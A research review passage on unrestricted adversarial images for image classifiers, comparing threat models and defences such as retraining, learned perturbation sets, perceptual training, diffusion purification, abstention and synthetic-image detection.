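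Under the 2018 rules, any one of the 720 pictures would defeat the classifier if it also passed the stricter judging. All 720 together would earn 432 of a possible 1,000 points under the 2021 human scoring, with an average quality of 3 out of 5. The 150 mistakes that the generator makes anyway would not matter in either contest.

### Attack or ordinary test error

Those 150 mistakes are ordinary test error in the sense that nobody searched for them, and a critic might say the other 570 are no different. Gilmer and colleagues ask how the errors studied in this research differ, as a security problem, from any other mistake a classifier makes. Their answer depends on what a real attacker is free to do, and they distinguish five situations.

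| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | None that they found compelling |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't arouse suspicion | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries the required content | Image spam |
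| Anything at all | A mask or model that unlocks a stolen phone |

The viewers of the boxing match are on the attacker's side and will put up with an ugly border. Spammers don't start from a given picture. Images made from scratch fit these situations better than faint perturbations, which supports studying them as a security problem. But a thief with a stolen phone doesn't need the picture to have a true label. Static that unlocks the phone is as useful to the thief as a face, though it wouldn't count as an unrestricted adversarial example or a valid entry in the 2018 contest.

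Gilmer and colleagues also point out that an attacker may have an easier option than fooling the classifier. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, and detectors miss some intact ones, so carmakers have to plan for missing or undetected signs anyway. On this view, designing a car to be safe with an imperfect detector matters more than removing one exotic kind of error.

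An attacker who can use any picture may need only the classifier's ordinary errors. If a classifier errs on one photograph in 1,000, an attacker who tries 3,000 random photographs has a 95% chance of finding a mistake. High average accuracy therefore isn't enough to meet the standard of the 2018 contest, which is why Brown and colleagues let defences abstain. They argue that a classifier without confident mistakes would protect against both accidents and attacks, so the distinction between them would matter less to the people who rely on it.

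A clearer way to separate attacks from hard test data is to ask whether the attacker's method depends on the classifier. If it doesn't, it produces a fixed kind of picture, and the defender can collect examples, train on them and treat the problem as one of unfamiliar test data. If the attacker searches against the classifier, each new version of the classifier changes what the search finds, so no fixed collection of pictures covers it. By this criterion, ImageNet-A is a hard test set for any classifier that wasn't used to build it, while a GAN that keeps adapting to a retrained target is an attack. Even a defender who trains against one adaptive search may face a different one. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) observes that researchers usually build and test a defence against the same attack, although developers are unlikely to know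 every attack their system will face.

How much an adaptive search helps also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. In the invented example, an attacker who samples from the generator without steering it needs about seven pictures on average to get one confirmed mistake, and one who steers it needs about 1.4. The difference would hardly matter to a spammer who can send a million messages, but it could determine whether an attack succeeds when the attacker's account locks after three failed attempts.

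## Defences against images that are not perturbations

A limit on how far an attacker may change each pixel describes real attacks poorly, but it helps the defender. It defines a set of images around each training picture, all with the same label, which a program can search or prove things about. Most of the pictures in the previous sections lie outside every such set, and classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations misclassify many of them. Defenders have therefore tried other sets, and each defence should be judged by the set it uses.

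### What a defender loses without a limit

Let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ be all the images that a classifier should treat in the same way as the training picture $x$, whose label is $y$. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that do well on the worst image in each set:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

A certificate proves that $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in a set $\mathcal{S}(x)$, which Wong and Kolter (2020) call a perturbation set in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. This set is usually a norm ball, which contains every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The ball is convenient because $y$ is the correct label for every image in it. If a search step leaves the ball, the program can move the image back in, and under the max norm it can do this by clipping each pixel value. The ball's simple shape also makes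 it possible to bound how much a network's scores can change.

None of this works for the set of all images that people would recognise as a stop sign. That set isn't defined around a starting image, and a program can't check whether a new image belongs to it, because a program that could would already be the classifier the defender wants. Every practical defence therefore uses a narrower set or lets the classifier abstain.

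| Defence | What replaces the norm ball | Why the label should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The pictures that an attack has found so far | The generator or 3D model supplies it |
| Learned perturbation set | Changes that a generator learned from pairs of pictures | Both pictures in a pair show the same thing |
| Mixing of latent factors | All fine styles that a generator can draw | Fine style is assumed not to affect the class |
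| Perceptual distance | Pictures that look nearly the same as the original | People would hardly notice the change |
| Purification | Pictures that denoising can restore | Denoising should keep the main content |
| Abstention or detection | Nothing, since the system refuses some pictures | No label is needed |

### Three retraining results that seem to disagree

The simplest defence is to add the attacker's pictures to the training data. Alcorn and colleagues did this for the rotated objects by training an AlexNet on ImageNet together with misclassified renders of their 30 objects. They then tested it on random poses of those objects and of seven others from the same classes. The table gives medians over the objects.

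| Random poses | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 30 training objects, error | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven other objects, error | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| 30 training objects, error with confidence above 0.7 | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Seven other objects, error with confidence above 0.7 | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The network learned to recognise the training objects from almost any side, but hardly improved on the others. This is unsurprising, because with only one 3D model per class it could learn the colours and markings of one school bus without learning what school buses in general look like from below. The 6.7% shows that nearly all the random poses contained enough information for the network to identify an object it already knew, though not necessarily for a person to do so. Alcorn and colleagues think that many more 3D objects might help, but they expect more from models that make better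 use of 3D information.

Viewpoint-invariant training, which Ruan proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to camera positions, with the classifier training on bad viewpoints that a search finds against it. If $p$ is a distribution of viewpoints $v$ and $R(v)$ the rendered picture, the aim can be written as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{objects}}\Big[\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\, J(\theta, R(v), y)\Big].$$

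Six numbers describe a viewpoint, so a search can cover the possible viewpoints far more thoroughly than all possible pictures. But the AlexNet result shows that success on the training objects is weak evidence that a defence works on other objects. A convincing test needs adversarial viewpoints of objects that were not in the classifier's training data.

Dunn and colleagues tested whether retraining stops an attacker who can also retrain. Their defender was an MNIST classifier, and their attacker was the GAN that adjusts its own weights to fool a target. Each round had three steps:

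1. The GAN returned to its original state and trained for 5,000 steps against the current classifier.
2. It produced 80,000 pictures, which joined all the earlier ones in the training data.
3. The classifier trained on the whole collection until its accuracy was almost 100%.

In the first few rounds, the retrained GAN again fooled the classifier with more than 80% of its pictures. It could still do so 30 rounds later, after the classifier had trained on about 2.4 million generated pictures. The 2018 search by Song, Kushman and colleagues, which uses a fixed GAN, failed against a classifier after similar training of at most 300 steps, with 64 pictures per step.

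These success rates are based only on the classifier's answers. In the main experiment, people confirmed the intended label of 80% of the pictures that misled a certified classifier. During these rounds, the GAN was trained to fool the classifier in four of every ten steps, up from one in ten before, so it may have produced more malformed digits. Some of its later successes could be such digits, in which case the classifier learned some wrong labels from them. The experiment shows that this kind of retraining did not stop this attacker, but it does not show that the attacker could keep producing clear digits indefinitely. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that later work may find a defence.

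Poursaeed and colleagues report better results. They retrained classifiers on pictures from their StyleGAN attack. To leave out unrealistic pictures, they used only those that had fooled the original classifier in fewer than ten steps. They also retrained a network that labels every pixel of a scene, using pictures from another generator. For comparison, they trained classifiers on pictures from the 2018 GAN search.

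| Task | Source of the added pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures, before and after | Accuracy on attacked pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (LSUN) | StyleGAN attack | 88.9% → 89.5% | 0.0% → 78.4% |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | StyleGAN attack | 95.7% → 96.2% | 0.0% → 83.6% |
| Labelling each pixel | Attack on a scene generator | 67.9% → 69.3% | 2.7% → 60.2% |
| MNIST | 2018 GAN search | 99.5% → 98.2% | 12.8% → 84.5% |
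| SVHN | 2018 GAN search | 97.8% → 96.4% | 14.9% → 86.4% |
| CelebA | 2018 GAN search | 98.0% → 96.9% | 16.2% → 85.9% |

Training on small perturbations usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures, but the first three rows show gains. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute them to realism, since StyleGAN keeps the attacked pictures close to real ones. Correct labels may matter as much, because wrong labels in the training data would lower clean accuracy. People confirmed about 99% of the labels in the StyleGAN attack on scenes, cars and cats, but only about half of the labels for 1s in the 2018 attack on certified classifiers. The gains are small, between 0.5 and 1.4 points, and extra data alone might explain them, since the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on the same number of unattacked StyleGAN pictures.

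The attacked pictures in the last column seem to have been made to fool the original classifier, since its accuracy on two of the sets is exactly zero. If so, the 78.4% shows that the retrained classifier copes with the old attack, but it doesn't show how that classifier would do against a new search for images that fool it.

The three findings are compatible because each study tested something different.

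| Study | What changed after retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alcorn and colleagues | The objects | Little improvement |
| Dunn and colleagues | The attacker, who adapted to the new classifier | The attack kept working |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Probably nothing about the attack | Large improvement, and slightly better clean accuracy |

Suppose an attack on classifier $f_k$ finds pictures from a distribution $P_k$. Training the next classifier on $P_1, \dots, P_k$ lowers its error on pictures like those. An attacker who searches again will find pictures from a new distribution, $P_{k+1}$, and nothing in the training constrains how much it overlaps with the old ones. Retraining is therefore a reasonable way to repair a known blind spot if the added pictures cover enough different objects, but it isn't evidence that an adaptive attacker will fail.

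### Allowed changes learned from pairs of pictures

Nobody can write down a formula for every way in which fog or evening light may change a photograph. People can, however, photograph one scene in different lights. Wong and Kolter use such pairs to train a generator $g$, which takes an original picture and a code and produces an altered version. The learned set contains everything that the generator draws from sufficiently short codes:

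$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The norm ball still applies, but to the code instead of the pixels. A code with a small norm can change every pixel a great deal if the training pairs contain such changes.

Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks trained together. The encoder takes both pictures in a pair and summarises the difference between them in a code. The decoder, which becomes $g$, rebuilds the altered picture from the code and the original. The third network takes only the original and predicts the centre $\mu(x)$ and spread $s(x)$ of the codes for its altered versions. Training penalises bad reconstructions and codes that are far from this prediction. A code has the form $z = \mu(x) + s(x)\,u$, and the limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the length of $u$.

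A learned set can be wrong, so Wong and Kolter propose two tests of it, using real pairs $(x, \tilde x)$. The first asks whether the set contains some picture close to the real altered one:

$$\min_{\|z\| \le \varepsilon} d(g(z,x), \tilde x) \le \delta .$$

The second test checks whether random codes are reasonably likely to produce something similar to $\tilde x$. They prove that a sufficiently well-trained autoencoder passes both tests, but note that real autoencoders may not reach the theoretical limits.

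Both tests check that the set includes real changes, but not that every picture in it still shows what the original showed. If some code turns a cat into a blur, adversarial training will teach the network to label the blur "cat", and a certificate that covers it will guarantee a meaningless label. Having people judge the worst pictures in the set would test this directly.

The first large experiment paired CIFAR-10 photographs with strongly corrupted copies, using 12 kinds of corruption such as fog and blur. The next table compares training methods. "New corruptions" are three kinds absent from training. The last two columns show accuracy when an attacker searches the learned set for the worst picture. Half of the real corruptions have codes shorter than 3.9, and three quarters have codes shorter than 10.2.

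| Training | Clean | Known corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case, $\varepsilon = 3.9$ | Worst case, $\varepsilon = 10.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted pictures added | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random pictures from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
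| Adversarial, on small pixel changes | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

Random pictures from the generator were more useful than the corrupted pictures it had learned from, probably because it can blend corruptions and so supplies more variety. Searching for the worst picture added three points over random sampling at the smaller limit and twelve at the larger one. The paper's text compares the 66% with 17.8% for training on corrupted pictures, but the 17.8% comes from the larger limit. The corresponding figure at the same limit as the 66% is 37.2%. The worst-case columns favour the third and fourth methods because the same generator supplied their training and test pictures. The results on new corruptions are a fairer comparison, and there the lead over training on corrupted pictures was about five points.

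The second experiment used about a thousand scenes, each photographed in 25 kinds of light, and a network that labelled the material at each point. At the largest limit, adversarial training on the learned set gave a worst-case accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. Under the real lighting changes, adversarial training gave lower accuracy, at 41.7% against 45.2%. A defender who expects ordinary lighting changes and no attacker would therefore do better to train directly on the photographs.

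### What a certificate over a generator covers

Wong and Kolter also obtained certificates for learned sets, with randomised smoothing. Here the many noisy copies come from adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the code $u$ instead of the pixels. If the most common answer has probability at least $p > 0.5$ under the noise, it can't change for any code within a distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

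where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 2.33. About half of the real corruptions had codes longer than 3.9, so certifying those would need more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify.

Such a certificate covers every picture that the generator can produce from $x$ within that radius, including combinations of fog and blur that nobody has photographed. This set extends well beyond the norm ball, but a real foggy photograph is usually only close to a picture in it, so the certificate doesn't rule out an error on the photograph. The average distance between the two in the corruption experiment was 0.005. If that is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical difference is about $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$ per value, ten times the change that caused GoogLeNet to misclassify an image in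 2014.

The smoothed classifier is also difficult to use in practice. It adds its noise to a code, so it needs both the code and the original picture, but a camera delivers only the finished picture.

Finally, every learned set is defined around an original image $x$. A digit that a GAN generates from a random code, or a stop sign in a new font, may not be an allowed change to any test image. If it isn't, the certificate doesn't cover it, just as the 2017 and 2018 certificates didn't cover the GAN's digits.

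### Mixing the parts of a code that shouldn't matter

Collecting pairs isn't always possible. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, use a generator whose code splits into two parts. One part, $z_\parallel$, may affect the class, while the other, $z_\perp$, should not. For a picture $x = g(z_\parallel, z_\perp)$, the set is

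$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp) : \tilde z_\perp \in \mathcal{Z}_\perp \,\}.$$

The first part stays fixed and the second can take any value in $\mathcal{Z}_\perp$, the range of values that the generator normally uses. The set has no limit on the distance from $x$, so a change of skin tone or make-up that alters most pixels is allowed. The label holds if the class depends only on the first part of the code:

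$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel).$$

Gowal and colleagues use StyleGAN and assume that its late layers, which mainly control colours, don't affect the class. To attack a training photograph, the program finds a code that reproduces it. It then replaces the late layers' style with a random one and adjusts that style along the classifier's gradient, within a small neighbourhood. It tries up to five random styles and uses any resulting error for training.

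In a test with coloured digits, the search helped when some colours were rare in the data StyleGAN learned from. Each digit had its own typical colour in the classifier's training set, so the classifier could learn colours instead of shapes. The test digits had random colours. When every digit was red, green or blue and 99.9% of the digits that StyleGAN learned from were red, a linear classifier trained with random mixing scored 53.56%. With the search it scored 85.00%, because the search looked for the green and blue digits that random sampling rarely drew. When the colours were balanced, random mixing did slightly better, at 88.55% against 85.07%.

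On ordinary CelebA photographs, the method raised accuracy at recognising smiles from 90.22% to 92.29%, which removes about a fifth of the errors. It also raised accuracy by one to two points on three other attributes. Adversarial training on pixel changes of up to 8 levels lowered smile accuracy to 89.29%. So training on large changes can help with ordinary photographs, which agrees with the StyleGAN results of Poursaeed and colleagues. These figures don't measure how well the classifier withstands a new attack.

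The defence depends on the split being right. Fine style probably doesn't affect a smile, but it would affect hair colour. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect split is rarely available, because it isn't always known which changes should leave the label unchanged. They also withheld the names of the other three attributes because they considered them sensitive, so readers can't check whether the assumption is plausible for those. The set is also no better than the generator, and Wong and Kolter point out that it isn't obvious what a set of this kind will capture.

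### Perceptual distance and unforeseen attacks

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) keeps the idea of a ball but replaces the pixel distance with LPIPS, the measure of visual difference that the 2021 competition also used. In simplified form, the set is

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, x' : \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le \varepsilon \,\},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a list of scaled activations from inside an image network. Shifting a photograph by one pixel moves many pixel values a long way but should change these activations much less. The set can therefore include shifts, slight changes of colour and faint noise together, which would need several different norm balls. The paper reports that LPIPS closely approximates the set of changes that people can't notice, and that training on it helps against kinds of attack that were not used in training.

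This would address a weakness that Kang, Sun and colleagues found in the defences of 2019, which gave ImageNet classifiers little robustness to attacks they hadn't trained on. In the 2019 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, they measured this robustness with a test called ImageNet-UA, whose attacks included four new ones. They also found that the usual test, which uses small changes under the max norm, gave a narrow picture of a classifier's robustness.

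An attack can be new to a classifier and still produce a familiar kind of picture. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* targets imperceptible changes to natural images. A bus on its side is easy to tell from an upright one, so rotating the bus falls far outside those changes. So does moving a jeep to a snowy road or pasting a cat beside a photocopier. Perceptual training may help against diffusion attacks that hardly alter the picture, such as the one by Hu, Wang and colleagues. But that attack alters a generated picture, so the classifier's robustness would have to carry over from photographs to generated images.

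LPIPS is also only an approximation of human judgement, and in the 2021 competition a score based partly on it predicted people's preferences poorly.

### Why purification leaves a clean generated picture alone

A defender can also clean each picture before classifying it, without changing the classifier. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which does this with a diffusion model. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture and then removes it in the usual denoising steps.

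If the attacker has added a perturbation $\delta$ to a photograph $x$, the noisy version is

$$x_t = \alpha(t)\,x + \alpha(t)\,\delta + \beta(t)\cdot\text{noise}.$$

Take $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.31$ as an example. A pixel change of 0.03 shrinks slightly to 0.0285, about a tenth of the typical noise at that pixel. The noise largely hides the careful pattern that misled the classifier, while the outline of a dog, which extends over thousands of pixels, remains visible. The diffusion model then draws a clean picture $x_0$ that fits what is left. Ideally, it chooses $x_0$ with a probability proportional to

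$$p(x_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t - \alpha(t)\,x_0\|^2}{2\beta(t)^2}\right).$$

The first factor is higher for pictures that resemble the model's training data, and the second is higher for pictures that match the noisy input. An adversarial pattern lowers the first factor and is too faint to change the second much, so it tends to disappear.

The method has nothing to remove from a picture without such a pattern. Suppose a diffusion model has drawn a clear crayfish in a net and the classifier labels it "chain-link fence". The picture already looks like the training data, so the first factor doesn't change it, and the second keeps the crayfish and the net in place. After purification, the classifier receives nearly the same scene and will probably make the same mistake.

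Adding more noise doesn't solve this. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes a trade-off in which too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much removes the picture's content. In a generated or rendered picture, the misleading part is often the content itself, so enough noise to erase the net may also erase the crayfish. The effect on a picture of a bus on its side is harder to predict. Such views are rare in training photographs, so the diffusion model might redraw the bus in a more usual pose or turn it into something else.

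Purification should therefore work best on synthetic images whose effect depends on a faint pattern. If Collins and colleagues are right that AdvDiff mostly adds an invisible perturbation to a generated image, DiffPure might remove it. A pasted object, an unusual pose or NatADiff's visible cues should survive. The turtle's painted texture probably would too, since Athalye and colleagues designed it to withstand camera noise and changes of view.

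### Tests of purification

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ with several types of classifier, and report that it clearly outperformed earlier defences. The attacks included AutoAttack; StAdv, which shifts pixels instead of recolouring them; and one that approximates the purifier's gradient and averages over its random noise. All of them alter existing pictures rather than making new scenes, and all except StAdv limit how much pixel values can change, so these results don't show how DiffPure handles the pictures in the earlier sections.

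Nie and colleagues report two limitations of their method. It is too slow for real-time use because its running time grows with the amount of noise it has to remove. It also can't defend against colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. This second limitation matters for attacks that repaint an object or change its lighting.

Some later variants try to ease the trade-off over noise by adding a lot of it and then using the attacked image to guide the denoising, so that the result still resembles the input (*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics*, 2023). This is sensible against a small perturbation, but it could be counterproductive against an image that was generated, composited or rendered, because the guidance pulls the result back towards the attacker's scene. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that the guided variants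 lacked basic evaluation and recommended settings.

The early results may also have overstated how well purification works. *DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the photograph-editing attack of the same name, reports successful attacks on purification and gives three reasons why earlier ones failed. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step and can vanish or explode. Storing those steps takes a lot of memory. The noise is also random, so the gradient differs between runs. These obstacles make attacks hard to compute, but they don't show that the defended classifier makes fewer mistakes.

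An attacker who makes new pictures can often avoid all three. The Adversarial Scenario Attack searches over written editing instructions by submitting pictures and reading the classifier's confidences. It could treat the purifier and the classifier as one black box, so it would need no gradient. The random noise would make the scores less steady, so the search might need more queries.

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to a picture, pass it once through a diffusion model and give the model's internal activations to a small classifier. They train only the classifier, which takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, choosing the noise level involves the same trade-off as in purification.

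| Noise step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 2% |
| 30 | 85% | 25% |
| 90 | 73% | 39% |

On ImageNet, one version was 61.9% accurate on clean images and 46.3% accurate under a weaker form of the same attack. Yagoda and colleagues say that the best adversarially trained networks are still more accurate in both cases, and present their method as an alternative that takes little compute.

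The study reports 56% accuracy under AutoAttack for the version with noise step 90, but only 44.4% under APGD. The AutoAttack figure should not be higher if both tests used the same pictures and settings, because AutoAttack includes APGD and normally counts a picture as correctly classified only if all of its attacks fail. The AutoAttack results for these classifiers are also all whole percentages, which suggests a small sample. Every attack in the study makes limited changes to an existing picture, so the study doesn't show how such a classifier handles an unusual scene.

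### Refusing to answer

A classifier that abstains doesn't need a set of allowed pictures. In the simplest version, it answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if its confidence is at least } \tau, \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The retrained AlexNet shows what this could achieve. On the seven objects it hadn't trained on, it was wrong in 89.2% of random poses, but wrong with a confidence above 0.7 in only 33.3%. With $\tau = 0.7$, it would therefore have abstained on more than half of the poses and still given a wrong answer on a third of them. (The figures are medians, so the subtraction is rough.)

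Those poses are random, whereas an attacker would look for errors the classifier makes with high confidence. Most of the searches in the earlier sections already raise the confidence in a wrong class, so an attacker only has to continue until that confidence passes the threshold $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ makes this harder but also makes the classifier refuse more ordinary photographs, which is why the 2018 contest required a defence to classify at least 80% of the contest's clean photographs correctly.

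Whether abstaining helps also depends on what the system has to do next. Alcorn and colleagues argue that a bus on its side should still be labelled a bus. A self-driving car that meets one can't stop at abstaining, because it must at least estimate where the object is and how it might move. A phishing detector can pass uncertain pages to people, but the one that Apruzzese and colleagues studied did this about 9,000 times in one month. An attacker who can cause many abstentions could overload the reviewers, or evade detection if the system lets unclassified pages pass.

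A more selective method would abstain when a picture looks unlike the training data. The automatic validators that Riccio and Tonella tested work this way, and they did no better than a rule that accepts every picture. Even an ideal version would abstain on harmless photographs of familiar objects in odd places, and it would accept the typical-looking pictures that a diffusion model can produce and the classifier gets wrong.

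### Detecting pictures that a computer made

A defender might reject every image made by a generator, using detectors that find the traces a generator or editing program leaves in the pixels. This could catch some of the GAN, diffusion and rendering attacks without any knowledge of which images the target classifier gets wrong.

Detecting synthetic images can't help when the attacker puts an object in front of a camera. The pictures of the 3D-printed turtle, a camouflaged model car and a mug with "lemon" written on a note are all real photographs. So are the pictures in ImageNet-A, which nobody altered. A detector that correctly classifies these pictures as not synthetic will let them through.

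The detector also rejects harmless pictures, because it checks whether a generator made a picture rather than whether a classifier misreads it. In an invented example, a website receives a million pictures a day, of which 100,000 are harmless generated pictures, 100 are generated attacks and the rest are photographs. The detector recognises 95% of generated pictures and wrongly flags 1% of photographs.

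| Type of picture | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generated attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless generated pictures | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Photographs | 899,900 | 8,999 |

Only about one flagged picture in 1,100 is an attack. A better detector wouldn't change this proportion much, because most of the flagged pictures are in fact synthetic. A bank that accepts photographs of identity cards may be willing to reject everything synthetic, but a content filter or an image search engine could not do so.

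The detector is another classifier, too, and an attacker can include it in the search. If $D(x)$ is its confidence that a picture is synthetic, the attacker can minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda\, D(x),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that rewards fooling the target classifier and $\lambda$ sets the weight of fooling the detector. This makes the search harder, because one picture now has to fool both models. A defender who wants to know how much harder has to test the detector against an attacker who knows about it, not on a fixed collection of generated pictures.
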